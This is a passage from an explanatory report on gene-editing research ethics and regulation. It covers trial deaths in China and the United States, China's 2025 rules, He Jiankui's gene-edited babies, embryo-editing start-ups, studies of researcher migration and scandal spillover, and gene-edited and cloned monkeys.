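The omissions could have hurt other children. The science writer Jane Qiu (2026) reports in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that Chinese media called the work "a world-class breakthrough". Parents in the online group where Mei's father had first heard of Zilong Qiu began expressing interest in the therapy.

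Mei's parents had asked Zilong Qiu to withdraw the paper, and he had at first agreed. After it was published, the parents complained to the university, which took no action, and to *Nature*, which replied that the ethical issues "fall outside our purview in terms of data integrity". They then took their documents to *Science*, which on 23 July 2026 published its investigation with Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in scientific papers.

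Within days, the university had announced a task force and *Nature* had warned readers, on 29 July, that people had raised concerns about the article, including its data. Victoria Aranda, the journal's deputy editor, told Retraction Watch that the authors had never mentioned a planned human trial. The journal said it would decide on further action when its investigation was complete, and it does not seem to have retracted the article so far.

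The city inquiry found no fabricated data in the paper, but the team's actual methods differed from those it described. The authors had also presented data from one batch in separate places without explanation and failed to declare their conflicts of interest. The authorities dismissed Zilong Qiu and Yang and barred them from government research projects for five years. They demoted the doctor in charge of the trial, and the head of the ethics committee's office lost that post. Before the press coverage, local officials had fined the hospital about $3,600 and the doctor had received verbal counselling, but the public had heard nothing.

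A boy also died in a gene-editing trial run by HuidaGene, a Shanghai company, for muscular dystrophy, a disease that progressively destroys muscle. The news site STAT reported his death in August 2026, about 15 months after it happened, so he probably died within weeks of Mei. His doctors published the trial, including his death, in the journal *Cell* on 26 October. That is much better than the Shanghai team's silence, but it came after reporters had revealed the death. *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a third death, in a trial of a therapy from another company, RiboX Therapeutics.

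### Deaths under American oversight

American review has not prevented such deaths. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a University of Pennsylvania trial that used a virus to carry healthy copies of a gene into his liver to treat a rare metabolic disorder. The high dose of the virus set off a massive immune reaction. Fortune (2022) calls his death a major setback for gene therapy. James Wilson, who led the trial, later criticised the Shanghai team's response to its monkey results. KJ's doctors, in the same city, also targeted the liver to treat a rare metabolic disorder, but they did not use a virus.

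Gelsinger's case also resembles Mei's in ways that reflect badly on the United States. Diet and medicine had kept his disease under control, so he had more to lose than a dying patient would. The FDA later found that the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment.

Terry Horgan died in 2022 after volunteering for a CRISPR treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease. The treatment, carried into his cells by a virus, was meant to make a gene more active. According to Science Media Centre Spain, he received a high dose of the virus in a trial designed for him alone, and his brother ran the organisation behind it. Close personal ties between a patient and the people developing a treatment therefore also occur outside China.

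Patients died of similar causes in both countries, but the cases differ in who received the treatment, how soon others heard about the deaths and what they could learn from them.

A treatment with a one-in-ten chance of killing the patient may be worth trying on a baby who will probably die without it. For a child who can expect a normal lifespan, the benefit would have to be both large and likely. KJ and Horgan had fatal or life-threatening diseases, but Mei did not, and experts whom *Science* consulted doubted that the Shanghai treatment could edit enough neurons to help. Zilong Qiu himself had told her parents that a non-fatal condition would face a high bar at ethics review.

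Nobody can be sure the FDA would have refused Mei's trial, but its reviewers don't work for the hospital and would probably have asked for the missing monkey report. Reviewers can still let a bad choice of patient through, as Gelsinger's death shows.

Newspapers reported Horgan's death in the year it happened, while investigators were still looking for the cause. The public learned of Mei's death almost 16 months after it happened. Regulation doesn't entirely explain this difference, since Horgan's death became known partly because people around the trial were willing to talk about it. Several researchers told Jane Qiu, who has reported on research ethics in China for two decades, that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose adverse events.

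By March 2025 the Shanghai team could have read about the deaths of Gelsinger, Horgan and a patient in Pfizer's muscular dystrophy trial, all of whom had received gene therapy. The danger of high virus doses was already known. Mei's death could have added a warning about injecting such doses into the spinal fluid with only a steroid to restrain the immune system, whereas American doctors now often use stronger drugs. But for more than a year, nobody outside a small circle in Shanghai could learn from her death.

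Hidden deaths also distort any estimate of China's advantage. If hospitals publish their successes but not their fatalities, Chinese trials look safer and more productive than they are, and a foreign government that loosens its rules to match them is relying on an inflated record. Nobody has a reliable count of deaths in Chinese trials, so nobody can say whether patients die more often in them than in American ones. Three deaths could be a bad rate or a good one, depending on how many people took part and how ill they were.

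Investigator-initiated trials have given Chinese companies an advantage, and one terrible case does not cancel it. The Shanghai team also benefited from the light oversight, since Mei was apparently the first person in the world to receive gene editing directed at the brain. That lead lasted seven days, produced no treatment, ended two careers and damaged trust in other Chinese research. In August two members of the US Congress cited the three deaths when they urged the FDA to examine Chinese trial data more closely. Lovell-Badge thought that the team might have been too keen to be first, and that "they may have set the field back".

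### China's new rules

China had already rewritten its rules when the story broke. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), known as Order 818, dates from September 2025 and took effect on 1 May 2026. It covers new treatments that act on human cells or molecules, including gene editing.

The order is stricter for research. Only China's top-grade hospitals may run these trials. Laboratory and animal studies must first show that the treatment is safe and effective, and separate academic and ethics committees must approve it. The hospital then has five working days to file the trial with the national health ministry, along with the animal reports, the consent form and proof of funding. The ministry publishes a list of the trials, has experts evaluate them, and can suspend or end any that look dangerous. Hospitals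 may not charge participants. After a severe reaction, they must suspend the trial, have the ethics committee reassess it and report to the ministry within five working days.

Under the order, the hospital's own committees still approve the trial and the ministry hears about it afterwards, which was the main feature of the old route. Local approval can be strict, as Australia shows, but only if the committees refuse to approve a trial until they have the evidence.

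The new order might not have saved Mei. Xinhua is a leading hospital and would presumably still qualify. Its committee did not refuse the treatment and could have made the same mistake again, though the ministry's experts might then have noticed that the monkey report was missing. The ban on charging would have been harder to evade, since the hospital would have had to document where the money came from. The ministry would have learned of her death within days, but the public might not have. Haseltine, in *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates*, calls it an open question whether the change goes far enough on disclosure.

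The order is looser about selling treatments. A hospital that has finished its research can apply to the health ministry for permission to use the treatment on ordinary patients and charge them for it. Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that such treatments no longer need to be registered with the national drug regulator, a process that typically takes five to eight years. The hospital must show that the treatment is safe and has "preliminary efficacy". Japan allowed HeartSheet to be sold on similarly early evidence.

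The similarity to Japan is probably not a coincidence. Morgan Lewis says the government's main aim is to give patients faster access, but that it also wants to keep the value of Chinese inventions at home, since many Chinese developers had licensed their therapies to foreign companies. The firm also cites Japan and South Korea as proof that alternative routes can speed up innovation. One country's shortcut seems to be becoming the next country's model, which could start a race to the bottom if the ministry approves treatments that don't work or that hurt people. The order is too new for anyone to know whether it will.

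Much will depend on enforcement. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports that the ministry's draft rules for approving clinical use aimed to close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatment. Shanghai's health authorities have also begun special inspections of this kind of research.

Haseltine writes that officials in Washington are considering parts of the Chinese route, which supporters argue would let the United States match China's speed. But China's own government has just concluded that hospitals need closer supervision, and KJ's doctors already found a fast route through the FDA for patients like him.

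## Gene-edited babies and companies looking for permissive countries

KJ Muldoon and Mei received somatic editing, whereas the gene-edited babies born in China in 2018 had heritable edits. China had already forbidden heritable editing, and the scientist responsible used forged documents to get round the ban. People still often cite the case as evidence that China permits what the West forbids.

### He Jiankui's experiment

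In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose DNA his team had edited with CRISPR. The team had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter human cells.

The girls' father had HIV and their mother did not. The team had already washed the virus out of the sperm, so the edit was not needed to prevent infection at conception. At best, it could protect the girls against catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid in other ways. By the scientist's own account, the girls still carried some working copies of the CCR5 gene, and certain strains of HIV don't need CCR5.

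The Shenzhen court heard the case in private, but Zhang (2019) summarises its findings in *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice*, published in the newspaper China Daily. He Jiankui started the project in 2016, after learning that the technology might make money. With other people's help he forged ethics documents, and he recruited couples in which the father had HIV. Two women became pregnant and gave birth to three edited babies. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*, he also fabricated information, so doctors implanted the embryos without knowing they were edited.

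He Jiankui also forged blood tests to get around China's ban on assisted reproduction for people with HIV, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. The ban probably made recruitment easier, since couples affected by it could not get the same fertility treatment legally.

In *Chinese Bioethicists Respond to the Case of He Jiankui*, published by the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, four Chinese scholars argue that the parents' consent was invalid because the scientist did not tell them everything, made them sign a confidentiality agreement, and promised each couple 280,000 yuan (about $40,000).

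In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The authorities also banned those involved for life from working in assisted reproduction and from applying for research funding. Because no offence in Chinese law covered what they had done, the court convicted them of practising medicine without a licence. The bioethicists Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu, writing in the Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists*, called it "ridiculous" to reduce the scandal to this offence, though they welcomed the lifetime bans.

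Michael Deem, the American who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice University in Texas, was also involved. STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In 'CRISPR Babies' Project* (2019) reported that Deem was listed as senior author on a paper about the babies that the team sent to *Nature*. Hank Greely, a lawyer and bioethicist at Stanford, considered this strong evidence that Deem had played a significant part. Deem's lawyers denied that he took part in a consent meeting, but a video shows him in the room with potential participants. Rice told CNN (2018) that it had "no knowledge of this work" and opened an investigation, but the outcome never became public. Deem left the university in 2020.

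Renzong Qiu has called the case "ethics dumping" because of Deem's role. The label fits only loosely, since a Chinese scientist conceived the project, arranged its funding and ran it in his own country.

A Chinese scientist was the first in the world to break this limit, but China gained no advantage from it. The authorities suspended his research within days of the announcement, and his experiment led to no treatment that anyone could sell, so Premise 2 fails in this case.

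### Rules in China, the United States and Britain

In 2018 China's main rules on the subject were guidelines on embryonic stem cell research that two ministries had issued in 2003. The guidelines allowed laboratory work on embryos for up to 14 days and prohibited clinical trials of heritable editing, but they did not specify charges or sentences for violations.

Enforcement was weak too. In the Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?* (2023), the sociologist Joy Zhang and Ruipeng Lei describe how He Jiankui got past four separate institutions. Chinese institutions often knew little about what the others were doing, and the government was encouraging academics to work with private companies without building the oversight this required. He Jiankui submitted a record of the experiment to a national database, but no authority reviewed it. So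 premise 1 was true of China's enforcement, though its written rules were much like those elsewhere.

China closed several of these gaps quickly. In May 2020, it added an article on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code. That December, legislators passed a criminal law amendment, effective in 2021, that made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo.

New ethics review measures followed in February 2023. They cover hospitals as well as universities and institutes that work with businesses, and they penalise anyone who uses one hospital's ethics approval for research at another, as He Jiankui did. But Zhang and Lei point out that the measures do not directly address privately funded research, even though private ventures can also collect health data and biological samples. Researchers must now record their studies in a national database, but nobody has to review and approve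 those records, so a record like He Jiankui's could still go unnoticed.

In July 2024 a Chinese national ethics committee issued guidelines that call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" at present, but say China could consider it once scientists have resolved the safety problems and society broadly agrees. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes this as a shift towards supporting innovation. The guidelines' position is a conditional ban, much like that of many Western scientific bodies.

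The table compares the rules that apply to embryos.

| | Editing embryos in the laboratory | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| China in 2018 | Allowed for up to 14 days | Guidelines forbade it, with no specific penalty |
| China now | Allowed for up to 14 days, with ethics review | A crime since 2021 |
| United States | Legal in most states with private or state money, but not federal money | The FDA may not accept an application, but no criminal law is aimed at it |
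| Britain | Allowed for up to 14 days with a licence from the fertility regulator | A crime |

A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which the same article cites, found that 11, including China, Britain and the United States, allowed researchers to edit embryos they would not implant. The survey found no country that allowed heritable editing.

Law professor Jacob Sherkow argued in a University of Illinois news release that the yearly budget clause that stops the FDA from reviewing applications may have a gap, because its plain words do not cover the editing of sperm and eggs, which legislators never discussed. The opposing argument is that anyone who fertilises an egg with edited sperm has, in the clause's words, "intentionally created or modified" an embryo to carry a heritable change. No court seems to have ruled on this.

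### The dispute over an "ethical divide"

The claim that China and the West have different research ethics was already popular three years before the gene-edited babies were born. In April 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first attempt to edit human embryos. The team tried to edit the gene behind beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, in embryos that hospitals had discarded because they could not develop into babies.

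*Nature* and *Science* had turned the paper down. Edward Lanphier, who chaired the American company Sangamo BioSciences, and others condemned the research in "Don't edit the human germ line". The New York Times' *A Scientific Ethical Divide Between China and West* (2015) reported that some experts worried that Chinese researchers were "stepping over ethical boundaries long accepted in the West". The Genetic Literacy Project's extract from that article quotes Huso Yi, a bioethics researcher in Hong Kong, who doubted that China wanted a moratorium and said people were saying that nobody could stop "the train of mainland Chinese genetics".

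The Conversation's *CRISPR gene editing controversy shows old ideas about East and West* objects that scientists could have done the same experiment in some Western countries, including Britain. Western scientists soon did experiments of this kind. In 2016 the British regulator allowed Kathy Niakan, a biologist in London, to edit human embryos for research. Within five years of Huang's paper, researchers had published more than ten such studies.

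Western opinion moved towards the Chinese position. In 2015 Renzong Qiu defended Huang's work by arguing that scientists should be free to edit body cells and to edit embryos in the laboratory, but not to make edited babies. Lander, Zhang and Charpentier took almost the same view in *Nature* after the 2018 scandal.

The response to He Jiankui's announcement is also hard to reconcile with a divide in values. *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure, Part 2*, by Nie and Neil Pickering, reports that 122 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once, and that over 300 other scientists and scholars soon put public questions to him. People in China compared his work with that of Unit 731. Of 36,352 readers who answered a poll in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, 25% supported the experiment, 38% did not and 37% were undecided. The readers chose to take part, so the results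 don't show what the country thought, but they don't suggest general approval.

The four bioethicists who criticised the consent process reject the "Wild East" label as a stereotype, and list scandals involving Westerners. In one, a scientist at an American university tested genetically modified rice on Chinese children without their parents' consent, which broke Chinese rules. Several American scientists also knew in advance that He Jiankui planned to make edited babies. One of them, a Nobel laureate, objected but remained an adviser to one of his companies. The bioethicists also cite Hwang's faked cloning papers as evidence that a scandal of this size can happen in a democracy.

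These writers also criticise Chinese institutions. The same four blame a policy that urges university scientists to run businesses but provides too little oversight, and they say He Jiankui ran eight companies. Nie and Pickering think an "authoritarian nationalistic model" of science encouraged his ambition. Zhang and Lei say the scandal became so politically sensitive that Chinese academics hardly discussed it in public. At an open meeting the two organised in February 2023, after He's release, he refused to answer questions about his plans for gene therapy. Chinese newspapers then challenged him for the first time, and he stopped recruiting patients online.

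The best-supported conclusion is that China and the West differed less in their values than in how closely they supervised ambitious scientists. Britain and the United States already allowed the embryo research that China allowed, so competing by matching China in 2018 would have meant supervising their scientists less carefully.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

The best-known companies that now want to edit embryos are American. Some looked abroad because they could not test edited embryos in pregnancies in the United States, and their founders present themselves as the responsible alternative to people like He Jiankui. Undark (2026) describes an accelerating commercial push and reports that three start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were considering embryo editing for human pregnancies in 2025.

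**Preventive**, a gene-editing company, has raised about $30 million. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, studied under Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, and says he wants the "responsible advancement" of editing before birth to prevent severe disease. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that the company was looking for places abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be more flexible. Preventive denies that it is trying to make a baby and says it does only preclinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. The report and the denial could both be true if the company was looking for a place to run trials later.

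**Manhattan Genomics** began in August 2025 as Manhattan Project. Its co-founder, the biotech entrepreneur Cathy Tie, told NPR (2025) that the company wanted to do this work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". She took the original name from the atomic bomb project to convey how important she thought it was to end genetic disease. Some observers thought the Trump administration might relax the American rules, given its support for deregulation and fertility treatment.

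By promising openness, Tie implicitly contrasts the company with secret experiments like He Jiankui's. She had briefly been married to He, but she said he had nothing to do with the company (Stein, 2025). By then he was out of prison and vowing to resume work on gene-edited babies.

Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 over what Tie called "co-founder conflict", and she started **Origin Genomics** the same month. She wants to offer heritable gene therapies and mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to keep a mother from passing on faulty mitochondria. She hopes to get around the federal restrictions through state "Right to Try" laws, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026), which is hostile to the venture.

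Right-to-try laws look unlikely to allow heritable editing in the United States. They let seriously ill patients take experimental drugs without the FDA's permission, but generally only after the drug has passed a first safety trial, and a federal budget clause prevents anyone from legally running such a trial of heritable editing. The laws were also written for dying patients, so they are hard to apply to an embryo with a faulty gene.

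By September 2026 Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company wants to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, and suggests that it may be time to reconsider the ban. This is a better argument than competition from other countries, because evidence about safety would matter whatever those countries did.

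**Bootstrap Bio** has since closed, so of the three start-ups that Undark named, only Preventive remains under its original name.

Companies in Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, can choose among the regulations of several countries or propose their own. Minicircle, an American start-up, has offered a non-heritable gene therapy there that is meant to raise levels of follistatin, a protein involved in muscle growth. Supporters of such clinics mostly argue that adults should be free to take their own risks and that the FDA is too slow, arguments that have little to do with China. Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and its Supreme Court later ruled that law unconstitutional, but Próspera kept operating while it pursued a claim against the government. Its permissive rules have attracted customers and publicity, but they have not made the island a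 centre of gene-therapy research.

There are older examples of the same strategy. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, two political scientists, cite accounts of American-based scientists who moved work on embryonic DNA to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine to avoid breaking federal law. The Ukrainian clinic has advertised that it has patients from the United States, Israel and Spain. Before his arrest, He Jiankui discussed with an American doctor a "genetic medical tourism" company to serve rich customers in China or Thailand.

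The best argument for the companies is that somebody will edit embryos anyway, and it would be safer for serious scientists to do it openly under a regulator than for others to do it secretly. A legal route could draw parents away from secret clinics. But it would require years of safety studies, and a scientist who wants to be first would have the same reason to skip them as He Jiankui had to forge his approvals. The argument is also weak for a company that goes to the Emirates to find looser rules, because it would be leaving the supervision that was supposed to make it safer than the secret clinics.

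Even a careful company would be working on people who can't consent. Referring to Silicon Valley's motto, "move fast and break things", Greely said that "the things you are breaking are babies". Jamie Metzl, who served on the World Health Organization's advisory committee on genome editing, told NewsNation that trying it now would be "Nuremberg style human experimentation". That comparison goes too far if parents give informed consent and the child would otherwise inherit a fatal disease. But most couples at risk can already avoid passing on a disease by screening embryos, so that justification would apply to only a small group. Some supporters want more than disease prevention, and OPB (2026) notes talk of making babies taller or more intelligent.

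### Whether scientists move to looser countries

A handful of companies is too few to judge how common regulatory arbitrage is. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024) tried to measure it in *Innovation and Interdependence* by tracking where gene researchers worked before and after scientists developed CRISPR as an editing tool in 2012.

The two collected about 120,000 papers on genetic engineering from 2002 to 2021 and used the authors' institutional addresses to work out which country each was working in. If someone's last paper came from Japan and their next came from Britain, that counted as a move. They included only researchers who had published before 2012, then counted the moves in each direction between every pair of countries each year.

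They also scored the rules of 39 countries from −2.1 (most permissive) to 3.3 (strictest), using three earlier surveys of national policy on gene therapy, heritable editing and laboratory embryo research. They rank the United States among the permissive countries, along with China and Ireland. One biotechnology expert they interviewed called American regulation of gene editing "the Wild West".

After 2012, stricter countries became less attractive to researchers. For each point by which a destination was stricter than the country of origin, about 0.03 fewer researchers moved there from that country per year. A two-point difference meant roughly one fewer arrival every 15 years. Across all its partner countries, Germany, which has strict rules, lost about 31 researchers to this effect between 2012 and 2019, or four a year. That matters to the laboratories that lose them but would have little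 effect on German research as a whole.

The political scientists adjusted for national income, research spending, patents and university quality. They also repeated the analysis on researchers in mental health and eating disorders, who have no reason to care about gene-editing rules, and found no significant change after 2012. One version of this check was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one among gene researchers, but the other gave a more precise estimate, close to zero.

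The study has some problems that these checks don't solve. It classes 27% of its employment records as moves across borders, which seems high. Different scientists with the same name can look like one person who moved, and the study only partly fixes this by removing the most common names. The study's strictness score also depends heavily on rules about embryos, but most genetic engineers work on plants, animals, microbes or body cells, so a German plant scientist who leaves for the United States may have reasons unrelated to those rules.

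He Jiankui's career shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of rules. He moved from Stanford to Shenzhen in 2012, the year the study treats as the turning point, but the city had recruited him through a talent programme that came with 1 million yuan in start-up money. China's spending on returning scientists grew in the same years as CRISPR, so comparing the periods before and after 2012 cannot easily separate their effects.

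Countries with strict rules also had fewer gene therapy trials and patent applications after 2012. The difference was about one trial and 180 patent applications a year for each point on the scale, though the result for trials was statistically weak. China and the United States, which both count as permissive, file many of these patents, so they may account for much of the pattern. There was no clear sign that scientists in strict countries compensated by working more with foreign partners.

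After the Hwang scandal, South Korea tightened its law, and four years passed before its national bioethics commission would consider a project on human embryonic stem cells. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt describe how Korean scientists then worked in the United States, where the rules were more permissive. Some cloned embryos in Los Angeles with eggs from American donors, and others worked on embryo repair in Oregon. Korea revised its law in 2019 after researchers lobbied for change.

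Looser rules do seem to attract researchers, which gives some support to premise 2, but the measured effect is small. The evidence also suggests that the United States already receives some of the benefit its politicians fear losing to China.

### What a scandal abroad does to support at home

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt also tested whether a scandal turns people against a whole technology. If it does, a careless country's mistakes can harm a country with careful scientists. The usual argument about competition leaves out this effect.

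In a July 2020 online survey, all respondents, who were Americans, read a short explanation of gene editing. A randomly chosen control group then went straight to the questions, while the others first read a fictional news story from January 2021. In it, scientists had caused an outcry by deleting genes linked to breast and prostate cancer from a group of infants without knowing the long-term effects. The story was set in the United States, Britain or China, but was otherwise the same.

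Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with four statements. The table shows how much each story changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| Statement | Scandal in US | Scandal in Britain | Scandal in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patients should have access to gene-editing treatments | −0.52 | −0.37 | −0.82 |
| The US government should fund gene-editing research | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.91 |
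| Most US scientists work safely and responsibly | −0.38 | −0.06 | −0.45 |
| The US should regulate gene-editing research more strictly | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.05 |

A British scandal had no statistically significant effect on trust in scientists, and its effect on patient access was borderline. None of the effects on support for regulation were significant, perhaps because support was already high in the control group. The other changes were statistically significant.

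Americans who read about a scandal in China became less willing to fund American research and treat American patients, although no American had done anything wrong. The drops were larger after the Chinese story than after the American one, but the difference was too small to confirm with about 300 people in each group. The survey therefore does not rule out a modest difference in how people react to scandals at home and abroad.

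The design has other limits. Respondents answered immediately after reading, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted even a week. The control group read no news story, so part of the effect could come from the mention of "designer babies" rather than from the scandal. A change of half a point to one point out of ten is moderate and may never affect a budget vote. Reported effects were larger among people who could name the country in the story, but excluding inattentive readers makes the groups harder to compare.

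Reactions to the 2018 scandal point in the same direction. In about 50,000 English-language tweets that mentioned CRISPR, the share of positive words among emotionally charged ones fell from about 61% to 50% after the news, and words expressing moral outrage became about 40% more common. Sentiment worsened after the scandal in every country with enough tweets to analyse, although it had not happened in any of them. Twitter users are not typical citizens, but these users were reacting to a real event.

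Countries with strict review also cause such damage. Doudna recalled that after Jesse Gelsinger's death, gene therapy as a field went away "mostly, for at least a decade". O'Brien-Udry and Pratt found more retracted gene-editing papers in countries with looser rules, but the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant when they compared the proportion of papers retracted. That comparison accounts for large research nations, such as China and the United States, publishing more papers.

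To add these spillovers to the two-state model, let *s* be the loss that a state suffers when its rival loosens and a scandal follows there. A strict state with a loose rival then gets −*a*−*s*, and if both loosen, each gets −*c*−*s*. A state with a loose rival still gains *a*−*c* by loosening, because its own choice does not affect the scandals its rival causes. A government that thinks only of itself has no new reason to stay strict, even though loosening now does more harm abroad. But an agreement to stay strict becomes more valuable, because it prevents a loss of *c*+*s* for each state instead of *c*.

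The damage a lax country suffers from its own scandals is part of *c*. In China that damage was considerable. Scientists there feared that the condemnation would chill their legitimate CRISPR research, and the government had to rewrite its rules.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their stated reason was that nobody can yet do it safely. They also have an interest in restraint, because their members mostly develop treatments for patients who are already alive, and those treatments depend on public trust that another scandal in any country could damage.

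## Gene-edited and cloned monkeys

Before He Jiankui edited the CCR5 gene in human embryos, he worked with a laboratory in Kunming, in southwest China, that disabled the same gene in monkey embryos. Cohen (2019) reports in *China's CRISPR push in animals promises better meat* that Niu Yuyu, who runs the gene editing there with the director, Ji Weizhi, said they had no idea he would try it in people. Their team was the first to use CRISPR in monkeys, in 2014, and Chinese groups have dominated the field since. Scientists in Europe and the United States who work on monkeys face protests, shortages and closer supervision, and some have moved to China. The work has gone where the rules are looser, as the competition argument predicts, but it is less clear that the rules are the reason.

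### What an edited monkey is for

Mice are cheap and breed fast, but they are poor models of some human brain diseases. Doctors diagnose psychiatric illness purely from behaviour, and Jennings, Movshon and Feng (2016) point out that much of this behaviour is difficult or impossible to model in rodents. Macaque brains are organised more like human ones. Experiments on macaques with a form of Parkinson's disease but no edited genes showed that electrical stimulation deep in the brain relieves the symptoms, and the resulting therapy has helped 250,000 patients, according to *Animal models in neuroscience with alternative approaches*.

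Experiments on monkeys also protect people. The Nuremberg Code requires researchers to base human experiments on the results of animal experiments, and the liver damage in four monkeys should have stopped Mei's treatment in Shanghai.

Gene editing lets researchers give a monkey a mutation suspected of causing a human disease, follow how the illness develops, and test drugs against it. But CRISPR sometimes changes only some of an embryo's cells, producing a mosaic animal whose symptoms are hard to interpret.

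Cloning avoids this problem. Scientists take cells from one edited monkey and use somatic cell nuclear transfer, the method Hwang falsely claimed to have used for patients, to produce copies with the mutation in every cell. The copies also share the rest of their genes, so if some get a drug and others don't, heredity is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

The Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai first cloned two ordinary long-tailed macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, born in late 2017. *Cell* published the work in February 2018, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Macaque Monkey Cloning by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2019). The institute's director, Mu-ming Poo, told reporters that the work "only demonstrated that cloned monkeys are possible" and that the goal was to show they were useful, BioWorld reported.

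In January 2019 the institute published two more papers. For the first, *BMAL1 knockout macaque monkeys display reduced sleep and psychiatric disorders*, its scientists disabled BMAL1, a gene that helps run the body's daily clock. The edited monkeys slept less and showed behaviour that the scientists compared to psychosis. The team then cloned the worst affected, a 16-month-old male, and reported five clones in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019). The figures for the first clones come from CGTN's *Chinese scientists clone monkeys in world first*.

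| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning ordinary macaques, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 2 clones |
| Editing BMAL1 in embryos, 2019 | 88 | 31 | 8 live births, 5 with the mutation, 2 of those mosaic |
| Cloning an edited macaque, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 5 clones, all with the mutation |

Cloning took more than twice as many surrogates as editing to produce the same number of mutant monkeys, though none of the clones was a mosaic. In *Editor's notes*, the journal's section editor, Chung-I Wu (2019), wrote that review and revision took no more than four weeks, and that some reviewers had asked whether anyone had checked the clones for the original monkey's symptoms. They were right to ask, because a clone without the disease is no use for studying it.

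### Colonies and money

Experiments like these need many monkeys. Jon Hennebold of the Oregon National Primate Research Center, one of the few Americans editing monkeys, told Cohen he had transferred "maybe 10" edited embryos in total. Ji and Niu, whose complex outside Kunming held 4,000 monkeys, routinely put embryos with the same edit into 50 to 100 surrogates.

The Chinese state pays for much of this. The China Brain Project began funding research in December 2021 with a first budget of 5 billion yuan ($746 million), and monkey studies are a key part of it, according to a *Science* article reproduced in the University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)*. In 2022 a government institute in Kunming was finishing a centre for 5,000 monkeys. The academy's Shanghai institutes had more than 1,000 and hoped to double or triple that number, and Poo said a centre on Hainan island might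 hold 20,000 within a decade. The seven American national primate centres together held 18,000 to 20,000.

Prices mattered too. In 2016 Li Xiao-Jiang, a geneticist who worked in both countries, said that a research monkey cost $6,000 to buy and $20 a day to keep in the United States, compared with $1,000 and $5 in China. At those rates, buying 65 surrogates and keeping them for a year would cost about $865,000 in the United States and $184,000 in China.

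That price gap has since changed. Kumar (2026) reports that the price of a monkey in China was rising toward 150,000 yuan (about $21,000) as drug companies competed for animals. ChinaTalk's *The Monkey Supply Chain* reports that American buyers may pay up to $50,000, and describes accusations of "monkey hoarding" in China.

Premise 2 is right that China has a large advantage here, but monkey colonies, money and prices explain much of it. Yang Hui, who edits monkeys' genes in Shanghai, told Cohen he left the United States because "it is harder to do monkey studies" there. He had also joined a state programme that recruits Chinese scientists from abroad, so his case does not show how much the rules mattered compared with the money.

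### Limits and pressures in the West

Scientists in the European Union used nearly 10,000 monkeys in 2008 and about 6,000 in 2011. In *As Primate Research Drops in Europe, Overseas Options Appeal*, Zimmer attributes the decline to a combination of public opposition, regulation and rising costs. EU law now allows experiments on monkeys only if researchers can show that no other species would do. This limit is substantive, but it applied only from 2013, so it cannot explain the earlier fall.

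In the United States, a committee at each institution reviews federally funded animal research. Anna Wang Roe, a neuroscientist who left Vanderbilt University for Hangzhou, estimated that her team spent a quarter of its time documenting the drugs it gave its monkeys, with an entry every 15 minutes. She called the rule "enormously time-consuming" but did not think it was wrong. Such records let an inspector check that an animal had enough anaesthetic, though the rule looks like a procedural burden. Her new university also gave her a five-year budget of $25 million.

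American laboratories are also short of monkeys. China supplied nearly half of American imports in 2019 and stopped exporting in 2020, at first to prevent the spread of disease. Fortune (2023) reported that 64% of federally funded researchers in a National Academies survey had trouble getting the primates they needed. In 2021 the national primate centres could not meet two-thirds of requests for monkeys not used in earlier studies. Looser ethical rules in America would not have reopened the Chinese supply.

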